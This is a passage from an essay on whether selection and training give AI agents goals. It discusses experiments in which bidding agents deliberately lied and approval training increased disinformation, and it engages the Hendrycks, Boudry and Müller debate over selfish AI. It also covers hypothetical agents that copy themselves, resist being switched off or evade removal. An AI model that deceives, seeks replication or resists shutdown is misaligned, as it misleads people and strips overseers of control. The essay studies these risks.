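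The size of the increase is also uncertain. The figures from before the rewriting match those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. With one proposal per session, the share of turns containing a falsehood should equal the share of sessions containing a falsehood, but for GPT-5 these were 64% and 94%. If the later sessions had more turns, some of the change may come from the format.

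The agents' reflections are better evidence that they lied on purpose. In a smaller test that used ten scenarios and allowed deception, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in its reflections in 80% of turns, and Qwen did so in 60%. Agents advised to win honestly in this test told falsehoods in only about 40% of their turns, but Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session with this advice (over five) than under neutral reflection (just under four). Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honest bidders need more intense rhetoric. But they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so the advice seems to have concentrated the lies in fewer turns.

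They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once almost everyone uses it. Testing for that would require a population in which strategies compete and some die out, but in this experiment one bidder could revise its instructions once. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) therefore describe what happened as an individual process rather than selection in a population.

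In the Price equation, each bidder counts as leaving one copy of itself, so the covariance is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. The change resembles the lessons in Sober's reading room. Competition affected the agents by giving them a result to think about, much as the admission rule affects children who hear about it and study for the test.

An agent could acquire a replication-seeking goal by the same route. If it lost a contract because its server had crashed, it might conclude that it should always keep copies running, and write that into its instructions. An investigator could then explain the goal from the agent's own notes, without knowing whether any other agent had ever copied itself. Ying's bidders, by contrast, kept their original goal of winning the contract and changed only how they pursued it.

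### Keeping the message an audience prefers

Training changes the weights, and some kinds of training look much more like selection. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. In the simpler method, called rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou kept the majority's choice together with its reasoning and discarded the other message. They then adjusted the model to make the retained text more likely. For a preferred text *m* written about a product *a*, training reduces

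loss = −log(probability the model gives to *m* when shown *a*),

averaged over all the retained texts. If the model gave *m* a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Each training step changes the adjustable weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. El and Zou also tried a method called text feedback, which trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of both messages as well.

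They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with posts by the untrained model, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won about 56%, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. In one comparison, the pitch from the model trained with text feedback described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. The original model's pitch didn't name a material for the case.

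Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. But approval and falsehood don't always rise together. In the exception, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with text feedback while the posts became slightly more popular. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although its pitches won almost exactly half of their comparisons.

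These results also don't show that the audience chose messages for their false claims. A livelier style might win approval and also make invented details more likely. The falsehoods would then spread with the style, as a gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one. Testing this would require checking whether false claims were more common in the retained messages than in the discarded ones. The results do show that training for approval can change how a model behaves with material it hasn't seen. That is some evidence of a new disposition, though only within the kind of task it trained on.

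### What learning explains about an individual

The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose clock collector appeared earlier, thought that learning could explain something about an individual that natural selection couldn't. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off an effect, as moving a computer mouse makes the cursor move. A structuring cause is responsible for the trigger having that effect, as the computer's hardware and programming are for the mouse moving the cursor.

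Suppose a pigeon gets grain whenever it pecks a key while a red light is on. After some practice, the light makes it peck. The light is the triggering cause of today's peck. The grain that followed earlier pecks is the structuring cause, because it connected the pigeon's perception of the light to its pecking. On Dretske's account, what an animal's internal state represents can be part of such an explanation. An internal signal in the pigeon came to control its pecking because the signal indicated that the light was on.

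In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske contrasted learning with inherited wiring. Some moths dive by instinct when they hear a bat. Moths that dived survived more often than others, which explains why diving moths are so common. But in Dretske's view it doesn't explain why a particular moth's hearing controls its wings as it does. That moth's wiring comes from its genes, and would have developed the same way if every bat had vanished the day before the moth hatched.

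Neander rejects that limit on selection for the same reason she rejects Sober's view. If the moth's wiring depends on several genes that spread one after another, she would say selection helps explain how those genes came together, and so helps explain the wiring. The moth's wiring would then have a structuring cause in its ancestors' history, much as the pigeon's wiring has one in the pigeon's own history.

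Sober's reply about parents applies to the moth, as it did to the bear, but not to the pigeon. The pigeon was alive before its training began, so we don't need a theory of identity to say that the same pigeon would not have pecked at the light if pecking had never brought it grain. Neander and Dretske can therefore agree about learning even though they disagree about the moth.

### Is training selection or development?

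The trained models seem to resemble the pigeon. But many writers have thought learning is itself a kind of selection. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from 1905, says that animals repeat successful behaviour and abandon unsuccessful behaviour. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith describes Daniel Dennett's view that every adaptive improvement depends on a process of generating and testing, and that the law of effect is an example within one animal's lifetime. B. F. Skinner called the pattern that learning shares with natural selection "selection by consequences". *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* counts the study of behaviour as part of evolutionary biology partly because explanations of behaviour take this form.

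Rejection fine-tuning meets Lewontin's three conditions, with messages in place of organisms. The two messages differ, the audience's choice decides which one the developers keep, and the model's later messages tend to resemble the ones they kept. The process becomes cumulative if developers repeat it, because the trained model writes the next set of candidates. El and Zou describe a single pass through the retained messages, so their experiment is closer to one round of selection followed by teaching.

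Training, however, involves one model, which leaves no offspring and displaces no rival. Its behaviour changes because its weights change, just as Sam's reading improves because of his lessons. Text feedback resembles selection even less, because the model also learns from what the audience thought of the rejected message. In natural selection, surviving lineages get no such information about why their rivals failed.

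Okasha (2001), in *Which processes are selection processes?*, raises another difficulty when he objects to a Darwinian model of learning through reward. Whether a series of responses counts as evolving depends on how many responses one groups together. A rat that alternates between the left and right levers changes its response every time if one counts single presses, but repeats the same response if one counts pairs. In rejection fine-tuning, the audience compares whole messages, which gives the selection a natural unit. However, the training step adjusts the probability of each successive piece of text, and many other kinds of training have no separate stage at which anyone keeps one message and discards another.

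Still, the two answers are compatible for rejection fine-tuning, because one describes how the audience selects among messages and the other describes how the model develops. Sober's point about the reading room holds for the messages. The pitch that mentioned silicone would have mentioned it whether or not anyone preferred it, and the audience's choice explains only why that pitch survived. But the choice also changed the model, which already existed and could have ended up different if the audience had liked plainer pitches. As with the mouse and his sperm, the sorting happens within one individual's history, but here the results affect what the individual produces next.

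So training can be a form of selection and still explain why the model it acts on has a particular disposition. This doesn't contradict Sober, who was writing about selection among individuals and never denied that an individual's own history explains its traits.

For a running agent, the answer depends on when the training happened. Suppose a company trains a model on long tasks and keeps the records of successful attempts. Attempts in which the model made spare copies of itself succeed more often because they survive crashes, and after several rounds the model has a goal of copying itself. If the company had kept only attempts in which the model asked an operator for help, it would probably have learned to ask for help instead. The model acquired its goal through reinforcement, as a pigeon learns to peck when pecking is rewarded.

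Now the company uses the finished weights to start an agent in Ghent. The agent has the goal from its first moment and has learned nothing yet, so in Dretske's terms it is more like the moth. The training record still explains the goal, because it explains the weights the agent runs on. But it doesn't describe anything that happened to this agent, unless "this agent" means the weights. If the company keeps training the weights while the agent runs, the agent can acquire more goals the way the pigeon did. An investigator would then need to know which goals the agent started with.

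## Arithmetic agents in a simulated market: what selection explained in an experiment

In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, an agent has only what it started with. It has no memory, gets no feedback on its answers and never learns how the market pays. If the agents' answers change over a run, it isn't because any agent learned. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the complications in the last few cases, such as borrowed modules and agents that rewrite themselves.

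Twenty agents solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. They all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their prompts. When an agent runs out of money, a rewritten copy of a successful agent replaces it. Claude does the rewriting, and neither it nor the agents have information about how the market pays. Pilgrim and colleagues did ten runs of 25 rounds in each of three conditions.

In the accuracy condition, agents pay a fine for wrong answers, and an agent breaks even if 80% of its answers are right. In the token condition, agents pay for the tokens they use, which are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and there is no fine for wrong answers. In the neutral condition there is no selection, so an agent's answers have no effect on whether it survives or leaves copies.

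The table gives averages over the ten runs. A founding lineage is one of the original twenty agents and all its descendants. The numbers of replacements come from subtracting the 200 founders in each condition from its total number of agents (386, 685 and 680).

| Condition | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Replacements per run | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (errors fined) | 37% | 94% | 18.6 | 5.1 |
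| Token (tokens charged) | 37% | 10% | 48.5 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 48.0 | 6.7 |

Token use ended up high in the accuracy condition and low in the token condition. Accuracy also collapsed in the token condition, which is more surprising because that market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Accuracy and token use were strongly correlated, at 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. Language models tend to do long sums better when they write out the steps, so agents that saved tokens by skipping steps also got more answers wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues give the p-value for the fall in accuracy as 0.016 in their text and 0.020 in a table, and either value means that chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

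The wording of the prompts changed visibly. Late in the accuracy runs, agents had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step". Late in the token runs, they had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator".

### The market without selection

Selection may not explain all of this, because Claude rewrote every copied prompt and its rewriting might have been biased. Suppose Claude tends to add "work step by step" to any prompt about mathematics because so many such prompts in its training data include it. Accuracy would then rise even if agents went bankrupt at random. In that case, the transmission term in the Price equation would be positive and the covariance term would be zero.

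In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without selection. The change wasn't statistically significant, meaning the runs varied so much that luck could plausibly account for the average rise. This doesn't show that the rewriting was unbiased, since there were only ten runs and the rise of 29 percentage points was about half the rise in the accuracy condition.

This strengthens the case for selection in the token condition, where accuracy fell by 27 points even though rewriting by itself, if it had any effect, seems to have raised it. The comparison is fair because the token and neutral conditions had almost the same number of replacements, so Claude had almost the same number of prompts to rewrite in each.

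The accuracy condition is harder to interpret, because selection and rewriting may both have raised accuracy. But it had far fewer replacements than the neutral condition. If the neutral rise came entirely from rewriting, and the effect is proportional to the number of replacements, then 18.6 replacements would raise accuracy by about 11 points. Accuracy rose by 57 points, so most of the rise would need another explanation, and selection is the obvious one.

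That estimate assumes that rewriting has the same effect on every prompt, which may not be true. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 rewritings by language models, with no selection. Texts that started at different levels of a property, such as toxicity or positivity, often drifted towards the same level. They call this level an attractor, and estimate it by fitting a line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original. A nearly flat line means that the final level depends very little on the original one.

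Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewritten prompt's accuracy is on average 40 percentage points plus half the accuracy of the prompt it came from. Rewriting would then raise a prompt with 37% accuracy to 58.5% on average and lower one with 94% to 87%, and repeated rewriting would bring both towards 80%. The neutral market copies ordinary prompts and the accuracy market copies prompts that already work well, so the same rewriting process could raise accuracy in the neutral market and lower it in the accuracy market. Subtracting one result from the other therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of selection.

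There is good evidence that rewriting by language models isn't random. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models make 300 successive changes to small programs and accepted every valid one. The median chain passed through only about ten different program structures, while chains of random edits passed through about 143. The wording of the request made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 1.7 structures per chain when asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when asked for "exploratory modifications". So a run without selection is an informative comparison only if it uses the same model and wording as the run with selection.

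### Generosity with two possible causes

This problem arises in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), which had no neutral condition to help with it. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives double the amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents went on to the next generation and six new agents joined them. Each new agent saw the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote a modified strategy of its own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

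Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, while groups of GPT-4o agents became slightly less so. In the best run for each model, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

One explanation is that Claude's agents rewarded generosity and punished free riders, so generous agents survived more often. The best Claude run showed some sign of this, but Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak. They also considered that Claude might make strategies more generous whenever it modifies them. This also fits the data, since new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less.

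An agent's strategy responds to what others do, so a new agent may give more because its strategy is more generous, or because it follows the same strategy among more generous partners. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out the second explanation. They say that a proper test would put new agents into a fixed population and compare their strategies. Choosing the survivors at random would also have helped, because any remaining trend towards generosity could not have come from the richer agents surviving.

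*HypoEvolve* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, in a system where language models propose and revise hypotheses about cancer. The system used the same method of revision whether it chose which hypotheses to build on at random or by score. Choosing by score raised the average by 0.075 on one measure and 0.128 on another.

The agents in the donation game also had more information than those in Pilgrim's market. Their instructions said that the best-performing half would survive, and new agents were shown which strategies had scored well. A new agent could therefore have worked out a better strategy, like a child who studies for the admission test. In Pilgrim's market, neither the agents nor the rewriting model had any information they could use to do this. The agents also didn't interact, so each one's accuracy depended only on its own prompt and the problems it got.

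### Why is this agent a silent calculator?

An investigator might ask why an agent near the end of a token run has the words "You are a silent calculator" in its prompt. The instruction could have got there in several ways.

The agent's parent may have had the same words in its prompt, and Claude may have left them unchanged. In that case, the agent has the instruction because its parent had it. This is correct, but we still have to explain why the parent had the instruction, just as we still have to explain why a bear's parent had thick fur when we say the bear inherited it.

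Or the parent's prompt may have said something like "give only the final answer", which Claude turned into "You are a silent calculator". Selection didn't influence this wording, because Claude didn't know that tokens cost money. A model's output also varies between attempts, so the same parent might have produced a wordy copy on another attempt.

Further back, the investigator might find that one of the twenty founders already had a terse prompt, and that copies of it replaced the wordy founders when they went bankrupt. That would be sorting, and it would explain why a descendant of the terse founder is running here rather than a descendant of a wordy one. As with the children in the reading room, it wouldn't explain how that founder came to have a terse prompt.

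Finally, perhaps no founder had a prompt like this. Claude might have added "be concise" to the prompt of one agent, which then did well and left copies. It might then have added "show no steps" to the prompt of one of the copies, and only then arrived at a silent calculator. This would be cumulative selection, which Neander's argument requires. In the other histories, selection at most preserves an instruction that something else produced.

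Pilgrim and colleagues write that selection acts "upon the composition of the population" rather than directly on agents. This resembles Sober's view, but they are asking whether making each model safe is enough to control a whole system of agents. Neander could also accept the remark, because the population's composition in one round affects which prompts Claude rewrites in the next.

### Counting the replacements

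The number of replacements gives a rough way to tell sorting from the build-up of edits. A founding lineage dies out when its last member goes bankrupt, so each extinction accounts for one replacement. In the accuracy condition, runs averaged 18.6 replacements, and an average of 14.9 of the 20 founding lineages died out. About four in five replacements therefore ended a founding lineage, and on average fewer than four per run did not.

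The same numbers allow an estimate of how often Claude had rewritten the prompts. Each replacement prompt has been rewritten one more time than its parent. If the prompts of bankrupt agents and copied agents had been rewritten equally often, each replacement would raise the average over the twenty places by one twentieth. That gives about 0.9 rewritings per prompt by the end of an accuracy run and 2.4 by the end of a token or neutral run. The estimate is rough for the two markets with selection, where the prompts of bankrupt and successful agents may have been rewritten different numbers of times. Still, edits can't build up much when the typical prompt has been rewritten only once.

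Sorting alone could produce the rise in accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six founders get 95% of their answers right and fourteen get 12%, for an average of 37%. If the fourteen go bankrupt and equally accurate copies of the other six replace them, the average rises to 95%, even though Claude hasn't improved any prompts.

The payment rule probably explains why there were so few replacements. An agent that gets more than 80% of its answers right makes money, so once nearly every agent was doing that, hardly any went bankrupt. New prompts appeared only after a bankruptcy, so selection could then change very little.

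But rewriting could still have improved accuracy, even with few replacements. Suppose instead that five founders survive with an accuracy of 82%, just enough to stay in business, and their fifteen rewritten copies average 98%. The overall average is again 94%. Sorting would have removed the bad founders, but a single round of rewriting would have produced much of the remaining improvement. Selection still wouldn't be cumulative, since no edit had to spread before another could follow.

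In the token condition, an average of 18.7 founding lineages died out per run, which accounts for fewer than half of the 48.5 replacements. Because an average of 1.3 lineages survived, at least seven of the ten runs must have ended with every agent descended from one founder, which happened in none of the neutral runs. Once a run had only one lineage left, selection could no longer act between founders' lineages, so any further change in the prompts had to come from Claude's edits and from selection among the edited copies.

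The edits may still not have built up. If Claude often turned terse prompts back into talkative ones, the talkative copies would have gone bankrupt and needed replacing in turn. The market could then have made thirty replacements without its prompts becoming any terser. Accuracy rose in the neutral condition, which fits this possibility because longer answers tend to be more accurate.

Experiments on microbes have the same two sources of change. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of evolution experiments with yeast, concludes that when a population starts out varied, selection acts first on the variants already present, and new mutations aren't the main source of adaptation. A new ability can take much longer to evolve. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a long-running experiment with bacteria in which one population began to grow on citrate after about 31,000 generations.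 Rounds in the market aren't comparable with generations of bacteria, because Claude can change a whole prompt at once and may not need intermediate steps to arrive at "You are a silent calculator".

### What the archived prompts could settle

Pilgrim and colleagues have put their data, evolved prompts and transcripts online. Someone could use them to trace the silent calculator back to its founder and see when the instruction first appeared. If the founder already had it, sorting and copying are enough to explain the result. If Claude produced it in one step from an ordinary prompt, the rewriting matters most. If it came after several edits, each of which had first spread through the population, the case would be a small example of what Neander describes. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis yet.

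The archive might also make it possible to apply the Price equation, whose two terms would separate the market's effect on token use from the effect of Claude's rewriting. This would require comparing each agent's token use with its parent's and counting the copies each agent left in every round.

However, the usual transmission term counts only offspring that exist. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the example of sick individuals that don't reproduce. If they did, their offspring might differ greatly from them, but the term leaves out that possible difference. Similarly, the market never copied bankrupt agents, so we can't tell from the records what Claude would have done with their prompts. It might have turned many bad prompts into good ones. Frank gives another version of the equation in which the transmission term doesn't depend on how many offspring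 anyone leaves, but using it here would mean giving Claude the failed prompts and asking it to rewrite them.

New runs could separate sorting from rewriting more directly, for example by starting all twenty agents with the same prompt. *The Dynamics of Adaptation to Stress from Standing Genetic Variation* notes that many experiments with microbes begin with genetically identical populations, which can adapt only through new mutations. If identical agents still ended up as silent calculators, the sorting of founders could not explain the result.

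Another test is to keep the bankruptcies but copy the successful prompts word for word, so that selection can only sort the original agents. *HypoEvolve* did something similar by switching off all revision, so that the system could only copy and rank its existing hypotheses. The score rose by 0.034 on one measure and fell by 0.121 on the other. Arithmetic would probably give a clearer answer. If accuracy still rose to about 94% without rewriting, sorting the original agents would be enough to explain the increase.

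Replaying part of a run could show whether earlier edits mattered. Biologists have done this with the citrate population, which once included a second lineage that couldn't use citrate and later died out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, they took frozen samples from two points before the extinction, 3,500 generations apart, and started 20 new populations from each. If the citrate users had already evolved the ability to drive out the other lineage by the later point, the extinction should have recurred often in populations from the later sample and rarely in those from the earlier one.

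The archived prompts could serve the same purpose as frozen bacteria. Someone could restart the token market many times from the round 5 agents and many times from the round 15 agents. If silent calculators appeared often in the runs from round 15 but rarely in those from round 5, something between those rounds had made them more likely to arise. Repeating the test with neutral runs would help show whether the cause was selection or just ten more rounds of rewriting.

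Sober's reply to Neander would still apply to this particular agent even if silent calculators turned out to depend on edits that selection had spread. The agent has its instruction because of its parent's prompt and what Claude did to that prompt.

### From terse answers to goals

The experiment used one model, one kind of problem and very simple markets. Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted the rewriting instructions, population size and number of rounds after a pilot, so the results don't show how readily the same thing would happen elsewhere. They present the work as an example of conditions that are enough for agents to evolve. The example is convincing, especially in the token condition, where accuracy fell even though the rewriting seemed to push it upward.

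The experiment measured behaviour, namely accuracy and token use. An agent that answers without showing its working might have the goal of saving tokens, or it might just be following an instruction not to show its working. Its behaviour on a sum would be the same either way. But on a task where writing a short note now would save many tokens later, an agent with the goal of saving tokens should write the note, while an agent that was only following the instruction should stay silent. The results don't show which the agents would do.

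The market also doesn't affect whether agents come to want copies of themselves. A silent calculator leaves more copies than a talkative agent because the researchers' program copies agents that make money. The agents take no part in the copying and cannot know that it happens.

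## Published warnings that selection will make AI selfish

Several authors expect competition between AI systems to produce agents that put their own survival and spread ahead of people's interests. This goes further than expecting some systems to become common, since a calculator can take over a market without wanting to be copied. Much of the debate goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the case for this warning.

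His argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies that hold back for safety will lose to those that don't. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The argument doesn't require agents to copy themselves. Lewontin's conditions can hold as long as there are different AIs, new ones resemble old ones, and some kinds spread further than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. No browser copied itself, but Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same technology as Chrome.

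He expects selfish AIs to win partly because they have more options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal. If other companies copy whichever agent earns more, the weaker rule spreads. A company will also hesitate to switch off an agent that runs half its daily operations, so agents that make themselves hard to remove will tend to last.

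Animals do help each other, especially their relatives and those likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither tendency would protect people for long, because AIs would be much more closely related to each other than to us, and once they far surpassed us we would have little to offer in return.

### Selfish in effect and selfish in motive

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. He says it needn't involve a selfish intention. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A lion that does this tends to have more cubs, but he needn't know or care about that. In the same sense, an AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish without any interest in being copied.

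This is different from what people usually mean by "selfish", which describes a person's motives. A mother who feeds her child out of love has an unselfish motive, but her care helps her genes spread. A man who avoids having children so that he can spend all his money on himself has a selfish motive, but he doesn't pass on his genes. An AI agent can also be selfish in one sense and not the other. A coding assistant that always tries to help its users might drive its rivals off the market, while an agent that cares only about its own survival might frighten its operator into deleting it.

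Hendrycks sometimes conflates selfish behaviour with selfish motives. After concluding that the most influential agents will be selfish, he adds that they will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which doesn't follow from a definition of selfishness that covers only behaviour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same step for living things, from the claim that natural selection promotes selfishness to the claim that an organism "only cares about" its own survival and that of its offspring. But it reaches the opposite conclusion about AI. It predicts that AI will be submissive and flatter its users, because people select AI for being useful.

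If "selfish" describes only a trait's effects, selection favours selfishness almost automatically, because it favours traits that lead to more copies. The alarming part of the warning is that agents will gain at other people's expense, and that depends on what an agent has to do to get copied. If the surest way is to be honest and easy to switch off, selection will favour agents with those traits.

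An agent's motives still affect how hard it is to stop. Hendrycks points out that radiation from a nuclear accident may spread, but it isn't trying to. If someone blocks one route, radiation doesn't look for another, whereas an agent with a goal of spreading might.

### Small balls and green balls

In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober described a toy that helps explain why behaviour is a poor guide to motive here. It is a closed tube with several shelves across it, and the holes in the shelves get smaller towards the bottom. Inside are balls of different sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. The smallest are green, and only they reach the bottom when a child shakes the toy.

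Sober says that there was selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* small size, because that is why they got through. Only small balls could reach the bottom, whatever their colour. Similarly, the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues selected for using few tokens, and the agents it selected were also bad at arithmetic.

Among agents that copy themselves, the copying plays the part of size, and the reason for the copying may play the part of colour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has a hundred agents:

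- Ten have a replication-seeking goal.
- Ten have the goal of finishing an enormous calculation, and copy themselves onto spare machines to speed it up.
- Ten have no lasting goal at all, but came with a setup script that installs them on any machine with free space.
- Seventy never make copies and simply keep running.

In each round, every agent of the first three kinds makes two copies and keeps running, so one agent becomes three. After four rounds there are 810 of each of these kinds and still 70 of the rest. Agents that copy themselves make up 97% of the population, but only 32% have a replication-seeking goal. Someone who inferred from the copying that nearly every agent wanted copies would be wrong about two thirds of them.

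Selection can begin to favour the goal itself if circumstances change. Suppose that after the fourth round the calculation is finished and a software update breaks the setup script. Agents whose copying depended on either one keep running but stop making copies, while those with the replication-seeking goal find another way to make them. After two more rounds, 81% of the agents have that goal. Selection now favours wanting copies, because agents that want them keep copying after the other reasons to copy are gone.

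Hendrycks expects self-preservation to help agents under many different conditions. The best way to extend his argument from behaviour to motives is to add that a goal that works under many conditions should outlast a habit that works under one. But this holds only if conditions vary enough for selection to favour the goal over the habit. In an unchanging environment, an agent running a simple script might even do better than one with the goal, because it spends no computing time planning how to make copies.

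Pilgrim and colleagues list Ramsey and Tao (2026) among those who warn that AI systems may evolve in uncontrolled ways. Writing in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Tao deny that selfishness is what makes this dangerous. If a hospital paid for its calculations as the token market did, it might end up with agents that got most of its doses wrong, and none of them would need to be selfish in any everyday sense.

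### Dogs that breeders chose for obedience

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that strong selection doesn't have to produce selfish animals. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has produced many meek, obedient animals, partly because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

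Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI is domesticated, since people at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5. It didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Animals that escape and start choosing their own mates have gone feral, and an AI that copied itself without human supervision would be feral too.

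They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on Lewontin's broad conditions, which also cover selection by breeders, to show that natural selection applies to AI. He then relies on examples such as lions and parasites, where nobody is choosing, to show that it produces selfishness. This is a fair criticism of the step from one premise to the other, but competition might still push developers towards selfish AI, as Hendrycks believes.

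Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technology safer. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and regulators and courts punish carelessness. Nuclear power became safer too, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it can go wrong in many more ways and its engineers understand it less well. They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed it for killing, as people have bred some dogs for fighting.

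Part of this disagreement comes from the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich apply it to an AI that understands its own situation and has survival as one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Their definition requires a motive, while Hendrycks's is about behaviour, so both could be right. Companies might keep choosing obedient agents with no wish to survive, and those agents might still push people out of one job after another.

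Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about feral AI. They would expect some AIs to seek dominance and resist being switched off if AIs competed for resources and reproduced on their own for many generations.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a longer warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

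One such system is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts it as a real case of evolution without a breeder. Tierra produced parasites, programs that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. This is good evidence that selection without a breeder produces behaviour that is selfish in effect, but because the programs were far too simple to want anything, it is no evidence that such selection produces selfish motives.

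Boudry sees little difference between ecosystems and what he and Friederich called going feral. He disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how close AI is to that point. They think some current methods are moving towards it, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system tests the new versions. Boudry replies that people are still the breeders because they chose the tests.

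The three authors also doubt that anyone controls reproduction when developers release models for anybody to download. Users, hobbyists and competitors then all choose which versions to copy, which they think looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners also bred their plants and animals without coordinating, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single kind of AI.

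Boudry is right that selection by many breeders is still breeding. But people who select for one trait can also get another that none of them wanted, just as a child who picks out the small balls gets green ones if the small balls happen to be green. El and Zou's simulated audiences chose the messages they liked better, and models trained on those choices mostly became more misleading. Boudry says that when bad actors breed AI for harmful purposes, the harm still comes from human intentions, but that doesn't cover harmful traits that nobody intended.

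Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose an agent fails disastrously on one task in 100,000. A company that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure, so choosing the agents that pass will hardly reduce the failure rate.

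In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years, without knowing anything about genes. This shows that people can breed for a trait without understanding what produces it, but not that they get only that trait. He and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene.

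Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that farmers didn't breed cows to be cleverer, whereas people do select AI for cognitive ability, which could erode the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents that broke into servers in the tests by Air and colleagues had many more ways to get round a person's decision.

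The two sides are closer on what would happen after an escape. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that an imperfect attempt to remove evolving AI would favour whatever AI was best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but expects an arms race rather than a final victory for humans or AI. He notes that computer viruses haven't infected every computer and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

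### How close is an ecosystem?

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS, and Müller and colleagues answered it in July 2026. They pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and to the self-copying that Air and colleagues reported. They accept that this ability didn't come from evolution among AIs, but say it makes a move into the ecosystem scenario possible.

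They are right that ability matters, since agents that can't copy themselves can't form such an ecosystem. But Air and colleagues told their agents to spread. Selection also requires that differences between copies affect how far each one spreads, and the results don't show whether they would.

*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. The authors replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people had known how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes before the pandemic.

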